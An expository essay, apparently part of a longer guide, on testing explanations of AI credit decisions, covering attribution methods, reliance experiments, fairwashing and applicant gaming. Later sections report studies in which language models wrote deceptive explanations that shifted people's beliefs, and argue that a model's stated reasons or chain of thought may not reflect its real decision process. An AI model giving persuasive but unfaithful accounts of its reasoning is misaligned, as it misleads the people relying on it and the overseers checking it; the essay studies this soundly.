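- She earns €2,900 and pays €900.
- Her credit history is 30 months long.

All four statements are true of the model, and any of them could go in the letter. Each change would have been enough on its own, so none was necessary. A letter that mentions only the debts may make her think she has to pay them off, when finding a better job or waiting might be easier.

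Rudin argues that the bank should offer the change the applicant would find least burdensome, but the bank rarely knows which change that is, and the applicant may not know until she tries. Software usually looks for the smallest change instead, so somebody has to decide how many euros of debt are equivalent to a month of credit history. The bank could avoid much of this problem by listing several changes and letting the applicant choose.

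It should also check whether each change could happen by itself. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, her time in her current job falls to zero. If the model also uses time in current job, she could earn €3,400 a month and still score below 55. The statement about her income would then have been true of the model but bad advice.

Running the model once more with the changed input is enough to check a counterfactual explanation, but the result doesn't show whether the model's behaviour is reasonable. For example, an applicant may learn that she would have been approved with a longer credit history, but not whether the model overlooked her repayments abroad.

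### Testing an explanation against the model

An attribution is harder to check because no single run of the model would show that +7.5 is right, so researchers have looked for indirect tests.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. The study replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change. Some methods passed, but the heatmaps from others, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed as the upper layers became random. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

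In Rudin's example of how such pictures mislead, the heatmap for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks almost identical to the one for why the same photograph might show a flute. Someone who saw only the first would probably find it convincing, because it highlights the dog. Sheh and Monteath distinguish between explanations that identify the inputs a system used and those that also show how it used them. Even a faithful heatmap only identifies the inputs.

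The bank can adapt Adebayo's test by shuffling the repayment records among past customers and training the model again. The new model cannot have learned who repays. If the explanation software still gives much the same reasons for the same people, those reasons do not come from what the original model learned. Passing the test does not prove that the explanations are correct, because they can change when the model changes and still describe it wrongly.

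Another warning sign is that different methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that most often ran into this at work and had no principled way to settle it. Many used whichever method they preferred. Disagreement does not always mean that one method is wrong, since the two columns of the Shapley table differ but are answers to different questions. But if LIME attributes the refusal to the applicant's debt and SHAP attributes it to her credit history, the bank needs a better reason than habit for choosing one. Agreement between methods does not prove that they are right either, because similar methods can share a fault.

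A better test compares explanations with a known answer. Eisenberg and colleagues did this with artificial data, where they had written the rules that determined each outcome and so knew which inputs mattered in each case. They gave the model TabICLv2 example cases with their outcomes and had it predict the outcomes of others. They then used several methods to pick the most important inputs for each prediction, giving each method the correct number to pick. A score of 1 means a method found exactly the right inputs. On three of the four tasks, LIME and SHAP scored between 0.52 and 0.71, so they often picked wrong inputs even with the correct number provided. On the fourth, LIME scored 0.96 and SHAP only 0.56.

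The results show that the two methods produced very different explanations of the same model, and that a bank could not have told from the explanations alone which one to believe. They do not prove that LIME described the model better, because the known answer concerns the rule that produced the data, and TabICLv2 may have relied on something else. On the fourth task, some inputs outside the correct set also contained clues to the outcome. If the model used those clues, a faithful explanation would have included them and lost points.

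A deletion test checks the explanation more directly against the model. The tester replaces the inputs with average values, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and checks whether the model's confidence in its answer falls steadily. This test also has a weakness, because a high score can mean that a model is easy to explain rather than accurate. Eisenberg and colleagues found that a stripped-down version of TICL³ scored better than the full version (0.61 against 0.53, where 1 is best), although its predictions were right only 76% of the time, against 90% for the full version.

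### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software might seem to be the solution, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably answer some of the questions people ask of them. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output, as +7.5 and −17.5 add up to −10.
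- **Linearity.** If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients tracks how the model's output changes as the input moves gradually from a reference case, such as a black image, to the real one.

The problem appears even in a model with a single input. Suppose the score depends only on debt, and our applicant scores 40 while the average is 50. By completeness, debt's share must be −10. In one model, each €50 she takes off her monthly payments adds five points. In a second, her score stays at 40 until the payments fall below €600. In a third, slightly lower payments reduce her score. The share is −10 in all three, so she cannot learn from it whether paying off a little debt would help.

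The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Take any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as "less debt raises the score" and "less debt lowers it". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that there are two models, one behaving each way, that give debt the same share. Let *specificity* be the lowest probability that the user gives the right answer across all models of the first kind, and *sensitivity* the lowest across all models of the second. Then

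specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for anyone who relies only on the attribution. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes people outside that range. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes some that behave one way near the applicant and change direction further away, which is true of neural networks of ordinary size but not of linear models. The proof shows that, in the worst case, the attribution cannot guarantee a right answer. It may still usually give one for the models that banks actually train.

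Bilodeau and colleagues tried to close this gap in two ways. They first examined a simple family of curves, *axⁿ − x*, with *a* chosen at random. At the point they studied, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. For each of 20 examples, they moved one input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded what the network did, which gave them the correct answers to check the explanations against. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at identifying whether to increase or decrease an input, or whether the network was sensitive to it. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the example sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

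These experiments are better evidence than a benchmark of artificial data, because the answer came from the model. However, they used small networks, not the boosted trees that lenders often pair with SHAP.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, about rankings of correlated inputs. When several models fit the data equally well, one may rely more on income and another more on debt. No single ranking can put every input in order and match both models. This is not a problem for one refusal letter, which concerns only the model that made the decision. It becomes a problem when the bank replaces that model with a retrained one that is just as accurate. If the applicant applies again with the same income and debts, she may receive her reasons in a different order, even though both letters could be faithful to the models behind them.

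### Which questions an attribution can answer

People who defend attributions can reply that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a different question from the one SHAP answers. SHAP divides up the difference between this applicant's score and the average, and it does that correctly by its own definition. A letter listing the factors that pulled her below other applicants needs something of this kind, though telling her what to change is a separate task.

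The reply is fair, but users often confuse the two. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. Values near zero do not show this. In the loan case, debt could have a share of zero because the applicant's debts lower her score by as many points as the average applicant's debts do, and her score could still change a lot if her debts changed.

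Attributions are more dependable for some models than for others. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. If it is additive, the share is accurate, but the bank should look at the curve to see what a change would do. For any smooth model, the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes at the applicant's position, correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, but it may not be useful for predicting the effect of a €450 change.

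These explanations can also expose crude mistakes. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and referred to the X-ray machine, not the disease. She thinks the developers would have noticed this with a readable model "or even an explainable model". A heatmap that highlights a printed word gives developers something to investigate, though a heatmap that shows nothing suspicious does not prove that the network is free of such problems.

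Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering what-if questions by running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. The calculation assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change, and the number of runs grows very quickly with the number of inputs. But a bank that wants to know the effect of one specific change in an applicant's debts needs only one run.

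The bank can test its letters in the same way. If a letter gives debt as the main reason, the bank can replace the applicant's debt with that of a typical approved customer and run the model again, then do the same for each of her other inputs separately. Changing her debt should raise her score the most. If it does not, debt may matter only in combination with another input, such as a short credit history, and the letter should mention both. Otherwise the letter is probably wrong. The bank can repeat this test on several thousand past refusals to estimate how many of its letters fail. If 8% fail, then about 8% of refused applicants have received a main reason that the model's behaviour does not support, and the bank should correct the letters or replace the model with one it can read.

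## Test whether the explanation helps the people who receive it

A loan officer can read a faithful explanation of a model's score and still make the wrong decision if she misunderstands it or finds it so convincing that she stops thinking about the applicant. If the bank relies on her to catch the model's mistakes, it needs to know whether the explanations make her better at catching them. Researchers call the aim appropriate reliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

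### How to run the test

The bank can give its officers past applications whose outcomes it knows. The officers decide some without the model, some with its advice, and some with the advice and an explanation. Without the advice-only condition, the bank would credit the explanation with whatever the advice achieved alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans under these three conditions. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI system's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction added 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the other 0.8 may be chance.

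The bank also has to score people's decisions separately for right and wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment that included only correct advice. In such an experiment, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often looks helpful, even if it would also make them accept wrong advice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's advice is right in 85% of cases. Without explanations, officers follow right advice 95% of the time and reject wrong advice 40% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one, so

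team accuracy = 0.85 × share of right advice followed + 0.15 × share of wrong advice rejected

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 95% | 40% | 80.75 + 6.00 = **86.75%** |
| Explanation that mainly persuades | 97% | 10% | 82.45 + 1.50 = **83.95%** |
| Explanation that makes the answer easy to check | 97% | 60% | 82.45 + 9.00 = **91.45%** |

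With the persuasive explanation, the officers and the model together are less accurate than the model alone, which would score 85%. The officers gain 1.7 points by accepting more of the model's good advice and lose 4.5 by accepting more of its mistakes.

If the model were right more than 93.75% of the time, the persuasive explanation would raise the team's score, because the officers would have so few mistakes to miss. They would still catch only one mistake in ten, so the bank cannot judge an explanation by the overall score alone.

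An officer who agrees with the model's advice to refuse the applicant may not have relied on it, since she might have refused anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, and measured reliance only where the advice contradicted that answer.

Another useful check is to show people false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons and their weights and showed the results to clinicians, who did not know the explanations were faulty. If the bank's officers decided equally well with shuffled explanations, the content of the real ones would not be helping them.

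A random sample of 100 applications would include only about 15 that the model got wrong. The bank can add more of these cases and then use the true error rate in the formula. But officers who see the model fail often may trust it less than they would at work. The test also leaves out the applicants the bank refused, whose outcomes it never learned.

### What people did with the explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in early experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so people did better whenever they agreed with it more. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

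Bansal and colleagues chose tasks where people and AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. When people saw the AI's advice and its confidence, they scored 89%, better than either alone. When they also saw highlighted words explaining the advice, they scored 88%, which is not significantly different from 89%.

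On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes without help.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped. On the logic questions, 63% of those who saw expert-written explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the group with explanations was no more accurate. A bank that only asked its officers whether they liked the explanations could easily be misled about whether the explanations improved their decisions.

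Schemmer and colleagues found a modest benefit. They asked 200 people whether each of 16 hotel reviews was fake, and showed half of them the words that LIME identified as most important to the AI's verdict. When people started with a wrong answer and received right advice, they switched 38.9% of the time with explanations and 29.6% without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. When they started with a right answer and received wrong advice, they kept their answer about equally often, 69.5% with explanations and 71.9% without. The explanations therefore reduced underreliance without clearly increasing overreliance, but final accuracy was not significantly different, at 56.3% with explanations and 53.9% without.

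Buijsman cites the group without explanations as evidence that people waste good advice, because the group's accuracy fell slightly after it saw the AI's answers. He describes the AI as 86% accurate, but that was its accuracy on reviews in general. For the experiment, Schemmer and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the AI was right only half the time and people had good reason to ignore it.

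Some kinds of explanation may make people more likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports that people followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time without explanations, 62.5% with explanations based on the inputs, and 70.9% with explanations that gave a predicted outcome.

A bank would most need its officers to notice a model's errors when the model has a systematic fault. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment on such faults in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to The Hospitalist, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from case descriptions that included chest X-rays, and were right 73% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without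 explanations and by 9.1 with them.

The explanations showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model, but most of the damage remained. The experiment was a web survey, and other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. Still, a bank should not assume that officers will reject a score just because the screen shows a bad reason for it.

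Simple facts about the model may be more useful than an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another experiment on hotel reviews and found that stating the model's accuracy did more than heatmaps to help people tell when to rely on it. But people may adjust too little to this information. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

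### Whether checking is worth the effort

Explanations cannot help officers who have stopped reading them. In 2022 Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications with the help of an AI system. Buijsman reports that recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks. The experiment did not test explanations, but it suggests that the bank should record how long officers look at an explanation as well as what they decide.

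*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. If the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, people should rely on wrong advice less often.

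Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and some people also saw its route highlighted. In small and medium-sized mazes, seeing the route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. The other studies found that this overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and also fell when people earned more for a right answer.

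Buijsman cites a similar result from de Jong and colleagues (2025), who designed explanations for a particular task so that people could check the AI more easily. The explanations reduced overreliance and improved overall performance.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. The route helped because people could use it to check the answer. It did not describe how any real model had reached that answer, since the researchers had simulated the AI.

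A loan officer can't tell from an application whether the applicant will repay, but she can check smaller things. If the explanation lists a short credit history as a reason for the lower score, and the file mentions ten years of repaid loans abroad, she can see within a minute that the model has missed those loans. The bank should include such cases in its test and count how often officers catch the mistake.

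Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, suggest also showing users how their colleagues responded to the system's earlier advice, when and why. They report that this helped people in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare judge how far to trust an AI system. An officer might learn that three colleagues had overruled low scores for newcomers after seeing foreign repayment records. The bank can provide this information even if nobody can explain the model, but it would have to keep officers from simply copying one another.

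### Advice from language models

Language models can explain an answer in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a heatmap but not always easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Overreliance was lower when the model cited sources or when its explanations of wrong answers contained inconsistencies.

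The summary also covers an experiment with 400 people that tested three other measures. Some people saw a permanent warning, some saw highlights on words the model was uncertain about, and some received advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but appropriate reliance generally did not improve, presumably because people also rejected more good advice. In some versions, people became more confident after relying on the model badly.

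*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people received one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when the advice was split into parts. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a significant difference. The effect of explanations also didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so these small gains are not evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. People can score higher just by agreeing more with a system that is usually right, as the loan figures showed.

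Showing people the evidence behind the advice may be better than explaining it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. These are correlations, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence. The bank could test this by randomly giving some officers the credit records behind a score and others a written explanation of it.

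By contrast, Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it when its accuracy fell. The explanations may have kept the others involved in the puzzles. Experiments that last a few minutes can miss this kind of effect, so the bank should repeat its test after officers have used the system for several months.

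Training is not a reliable solution either. In an experiment with 758 consultants, some used GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, on a business problem for which it lacked important context. Those who used it without training did 16% worse than consultants without AI, and those who had a short training session did 29% worse. Buijsman thinks the trained consultants probably copied GPT-4's answers more readily.

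### Two readings of the results

Most of the experiments with heatmaps and highlighted words fit the view that explanations do little for people's decisions and that institutions should spend their money on something else. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That result concerns human–AI teams in general, so it does not show that explanations are the cause.

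The other reading, Buijsman's, is that the explanations in these experiments did not explain the system, because people who saw them were no better at predicting what it would do with new inputs. This reading could excuse any failure if people dismissed every unhelpful explanation as not a real one. Researchers can prevent this by measuring understanding separately from decisions. Before officers decide any cases, the bank could ask them to predict how the model would score some new applications. If officers who had seen explanations predicted the scores well but still accepted the model's mistakes, the explanations would have helped them understand the model without improving their decisions.

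The experiment with the biased medical model counts against Buijsman's view, because the explanations did reveal what was wrong with the model. The maze studies only partly support him, because a route through a maze does not explain a model. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account fits both results better. They argue that explanations help when they make it much easier to see whether the advice is right. A faithful explanation may not do this, so the bank has to test for faithfulness and usefulness separately.

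Neither reading has strong evidence behind it. Suh and colleagues reported in 2025 that very few papers on explainable AI test explanations on people. In the medical imaging review, only eight studies (15.7%) had a low risk of bias. Bansal, Schemmer and Vasconcelos all used paid online participants, who had far less at stake than a loan officer and much less experience of the task. A bank therefore learns more from a careful test with its own officers than from an average of other people's experiments. If the officers catch no more mistakes with explanations than without them, the bank should not cite those explanations as evidence that human oversight works.

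### Whether the applicant can use her letter

The refused applicant has no advice to accept or reject, so the bank needs a different test for her. Ehsan and Riedl judge an explanation by what its recipient can do with it. They say many systems failed because they gave users information that the users could already work out, could not easily verify, or could not use. A letter that mentions "existing debt" to someone who pays €1,150 a month towards her debts could easily fail for the first reason.

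The bank could recruit volunteers, give each an invented application and a refusal letter, and ask which of several changes would have led to approval. The changes might include paying off a credit card, taking a better-paid job, or waiting a year. The bank would then run the model on each changed application and count the correct answers. Some volunteers would receive a letter without reasons, to show how many people can answer correctly by guessing.

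To test whether people can contest a decision, the bank can put an error into some of the files, such as a repaid loan that still appears as unpaid. It would count how many volunteers find the error and know where to report it. If most miss it, the bank could add the records behind each reason to the letter and run the test again.

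## Check who gains if the explanation misleads

A refusal letter can be true of the model and useful to the applicant, yet leave out what the bank would rather not discuss. Suppose the bank would have approved an applicant if her debt payments had been €700 a month, or if she had lived in a different district. The bank chooses which fact to include, and if it mentions only her debts, she learns what to work on but not that she has grounds for a complaint about the district.

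### The provider's choice

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, accept that post-hoc explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, for instance when a company develops skin-cancer software with the doctors who will use it. But a refused applicant may use an explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank benefits from one that is hard to challenge. Their argument runs as follows:

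- People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and only a true explanation serves these purposes.
- For a complicated model, many explanations fit the same decision, and nothing in the mathematics makes one of them the correct one.
- The provider therefore has to choose, and if its interests conflict with the recipient's, it can choose whichever suits it.
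- Outsiders cannot show that it chose wrongly, because each option is defensible.
- Therefore post-hoc explanations do not achieve their purpose when interests conflict.

The second step has good support. Explanation methods often disagree, and the bank also chooses each method's settings and the comparison group. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but their explanations for the same prediction could be quite different. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A bank with two equally accurate models could therefore keep the one with the more convenient explanations.

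The argument is less convincing for plain falsehoods, because someone with access to the model can expose them. But the bank with the district problem does not need to lie, and its letter about debts would pass a test of faithfulness. US law forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, though the lender's own method largely determines which reasons count as principal.

The bank's interests also partly overlap with the applicant's. It makes money from good borrowers, so it has some reason to tell her how to become one. Concern for its reputation gives it a weaker reason to be honest. Bordt and colleagues point out that people who explain themselves repeatedly lose trust if their explanations are wrong, but that this incentive is missing from a single exchange. Most applicants see only one letter.

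Payments from third parties can create a further conflict of interest. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) discusses explanations that carry advertising. In its hiring example, an applicant is told that learning to program in Python could improve her chances. An employer that earned a commission on Python courses would have a reason to prefer this explanation to an equally true one about work experience. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns more generally that explanations highlighting a few factors give decision-makers unchecked power.

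### Fairwashing, and who could detect it

The most serious abuse is fairwashing, which means using a manipulated post-hoc explanation to make an unfair model look fairer than it is. The term goes back at least to *Fairwashing* (2019). *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the practice will be difficult to detect. This research shows that a dishonest provider can give a discriminatory model an innocent-looking explanation, but not how many lenders do so.

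Refused applicants who pool their letters from the bank may still be unable to tell whether its explanations are misleading. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines this problem. Explanations such as LIME's describe the model only for people similar to one applicant, so to check her explanation, the group needs the bank's decisions on other people like her. Suppose the explanation covers only people who fall in the same tenth of the population as she does on each of ten facts. If those facts were unrelated, only one person in ten billion would qualify, so the group would have nobody to compare her with.

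Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed to check explanations grows as each explanation covers fewer people, and that it can become impractically large when a model uses many inputs. They conclude that groups of users cannot verify explanations in such settings, even with an NGO to coordinate them. The proof does not cover SHAP, whose explanations don't specify which group of people they apply to. Checking becomes feasible if each explanation covers a reasonably large group. As a partial remedy, the bank could report how many past applicants each explanation covers and how often it predicts the model's decision for them. Someone with access to the model would still have to confirm those figures.

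### What applicants do with the criteria

Applicants can also take advantage of an explanation. Once the bank tells people that high debt payments count against them, some will reduce their debts and others will only appear to. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) distinguish self-improvement from gaming and object to treating every response to a rule as gaming.

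The model estimated our applicant's risk of default at 9%, above the bank's 6% limit. She can cut her recorded payments from €1,150 to €700 a month by using her savings to pay off a loan. She could also pay it off by borrowing from her brother, whom she must then repay at €450 a month. These figures are invented.

| What she does | Model's estimate of her risk | Her actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 9% |
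| Pays off the loan from savings | 5% | 5% |
| Pays off the loan with her brother's money | 5% | 9% |

If 100 applicants like her receive the same letter and all qualify next time, then

expected defaults = 9 − 4 × share who really reduced their debts

The bank stays within its 6% limit only if at least three-quarters of them really reduced their debts. Otherwise it has approved a group that is riskier than its model indicates.

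The share depends largely on how hard each option is. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can improve, manipulate their data or do nothing. When improvement is easy, many people choose it, and when it is very hard, those who act choose manipulation. In every version of the model, people just short of the threshold prefer easy manipulation, even though it may fail. The bank can make manipulation harder by asking for bank statements, which will show the payments to the brother, and it can help more people improve by offering a cheaper way to restructure debts.

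The design of the rule also affects whether people improve or game it. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a rule adding up weighted inputs can lead rational people to put real improvement first. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) studies when, over a series of tests, a person who never games does better in the long run than one who never improves. A bank could use a similar approach by lending a small amount first and more once it is repaid.

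People can change some inputs without improving the trait being predicted. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where some lenders calculate credit scores from how people use their phones. Their app offered people money if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Making more calls does not raise anyone's income, so a change like this could affect only the prediction. When people learned how the rule worked, the predictions of standard models became about 23% worse on average. Björkegren and colleagues also built a rule that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake. Disclosure reduced that rule's performance by only about 8%. The app predicted traits such as income and intelligence, not whether people repaid loans, so a lender's losses could be larger or smaller.

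Disclosing a decision rule can even benefit the institution that uses it. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer who judges applicants by two features, one that makes people more productive and one that is only more common among talented people. While the rule is secret, talented applicants can rely partly on the second feature to stand out. Once the rule is disclosed, everyone acquires the second feature, so talented applicants have to invest more in the first. The employer gains if this separates the talented from the rest, or if both groups invest in the first feature and become productive enough.

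In the same model, applicants often lose because they pay for the extra investment. Both sides can gain when improvement is moderately expensive and nearly as affordable for less talented people as for others. A bank and its loan applicants can similarly both gain if the bank discloses criteria that really affect repayment, applicants can afford to meet them, and faking them isn't worthwhile. A bank that relies on phone habits has a better reason to keep its criteria secret, but less justification for making people change those habits to get a loan.

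### Explanations that persuade people of something false

Language models make it easy to write a plausible explanation for any conclusion. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how such explanations affected 589 people in the US. Each person rated 20 news headlines, some true and some false, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change the rating. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. About half of the explanations were deceptive, meaning they defended a wrong verdict.

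A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less effective at making people believe false headlines.

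Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not planned this comparison. This may be because people who already doubt a false headline can't change their ratings much when an honest explanation confirms their doubts, but can when a deceptive one contradicts them. The comparison with verdicts given without explanations is better evidence that the explanations themselves did harm.

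People who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first answer, were not significantly protected from deceptive explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the experiment, also reports that people who thought they knew a topic well believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation.

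In a newer experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested deceptive arguments about social issues on 602 people. In contrast to the earlier result, those with low cognitive reflection or little knowledge of the topic were more vulnerable. The experiments differ in subject and in how they measured knowledge, so neither settles who is at risk. Yeo and colleagues also interviewed ten people and found that a plausible overall story could persuade someone who distrusted its details.

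These experiments tested arguments about the world rather than accounts of how a system reached a decision, and Danry's team selected the better of GPT-3's explanations. The experiments still give a reason to worry about refusal letters. If the bank had a language model draft several versions and kept whichever led to the fewest appeals, it could end up sending persuasive but misleading ones without anyone there intending to deceive. The bank should therefore check separately whether applicants with good grounds for an appeal still make one.

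### What the safeguards leave open

An examiner with independent access to the model and its data could check the bank's claims without relying on its letters. Bordt and colleagues think the letters then become useless to the examiner, who should test the model directly. They are right about discrimination, since the bank has no interest in choosing explanations that reveal it. But the applicant still needs reasons, and the examiner could check whether her letter left out the effect of something such as her district. Explanations can also save the examiner work. *XAudit* (2022) finds counterfactual explanations extremely helpful for auditing which features affect a linear model.

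The bank can protect its trade secrets without publishing its model by opening it only to the examiner. It must still prove that the examiner received the model that made the decisions. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an examiner could always retrace the work of a large development team, even with all the code and data, and any serious attempt would need considerable staff and money.

A regulator could also require the bank to commit to an explanation method in advance, including the settings, the comparison group and the rule for choosing among counterfactuals. This would stop the bank from changing methods when it disliked a result. The bank could still choose a model whose explanations looked better under that method, and an examiner would find it hard to call the choice improper if the model predicted well. A bad method would also stay in use until the regulator changed it.

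An outcome audit, the comparison of groups that Krishnan recommends, does not depend on the bank's explanations. The examiner should choose the test data, because the bank might otherwise leave out the people its model treats badly. The audit would not explain the bank's decision to our applicant, and auditors often lack the data on ethnicity or disability needed for the comparison.

An interpretable model removes most of the bank's freedom to choose among explanations. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism doesn't apply to such models, but they knew of no research on how well these models work when interests conflict. The bank could still compare several interpretable models and choose one that uses an innocent-looking substitute for ethnicity. Applicants could also easily learn a short scorecard, so the bank would have to choose inputs that are hard to fake and check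 the supporting documents.

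## Judge what a language model says about its own reasons

The bank might replace its scoring model with a large language model that reads the whole application, recommends a decision and explains it in plain English. If the model recommends refusal, the loan officer can ask it why. She can also read its chain of thought, the text it writes as its reasoning before it answers. Both are easier to follow than a list of Shapley values, but either may fail to describe what produced the recommendation.

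### Why a convincing reason can be wrong

A language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time, using all the text so far to calculate a likely continuation. If the officer asks why it recommended refusal, it generates its answer the same way, from the application, the recommendation and her question. Nothing in this process forces the answer to match the calculation behind the recommendation. The model has learned from human writing what reasons are usually given for refusing a loan, so it can give a believable one whatever the real cause was.

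A language model's answer can be detailed and convincing but still wrong. Ehsan and Riedl asked ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had written. It invented the authors' names, which they noticed immediately. It also added a third, "cultural" dimension to the paper's framework, which had only two, and one of the paper's authors nearly missed the mistake. The officer never saw the calculation behind the refusal, so she has much less chance of noticing a false account of it.

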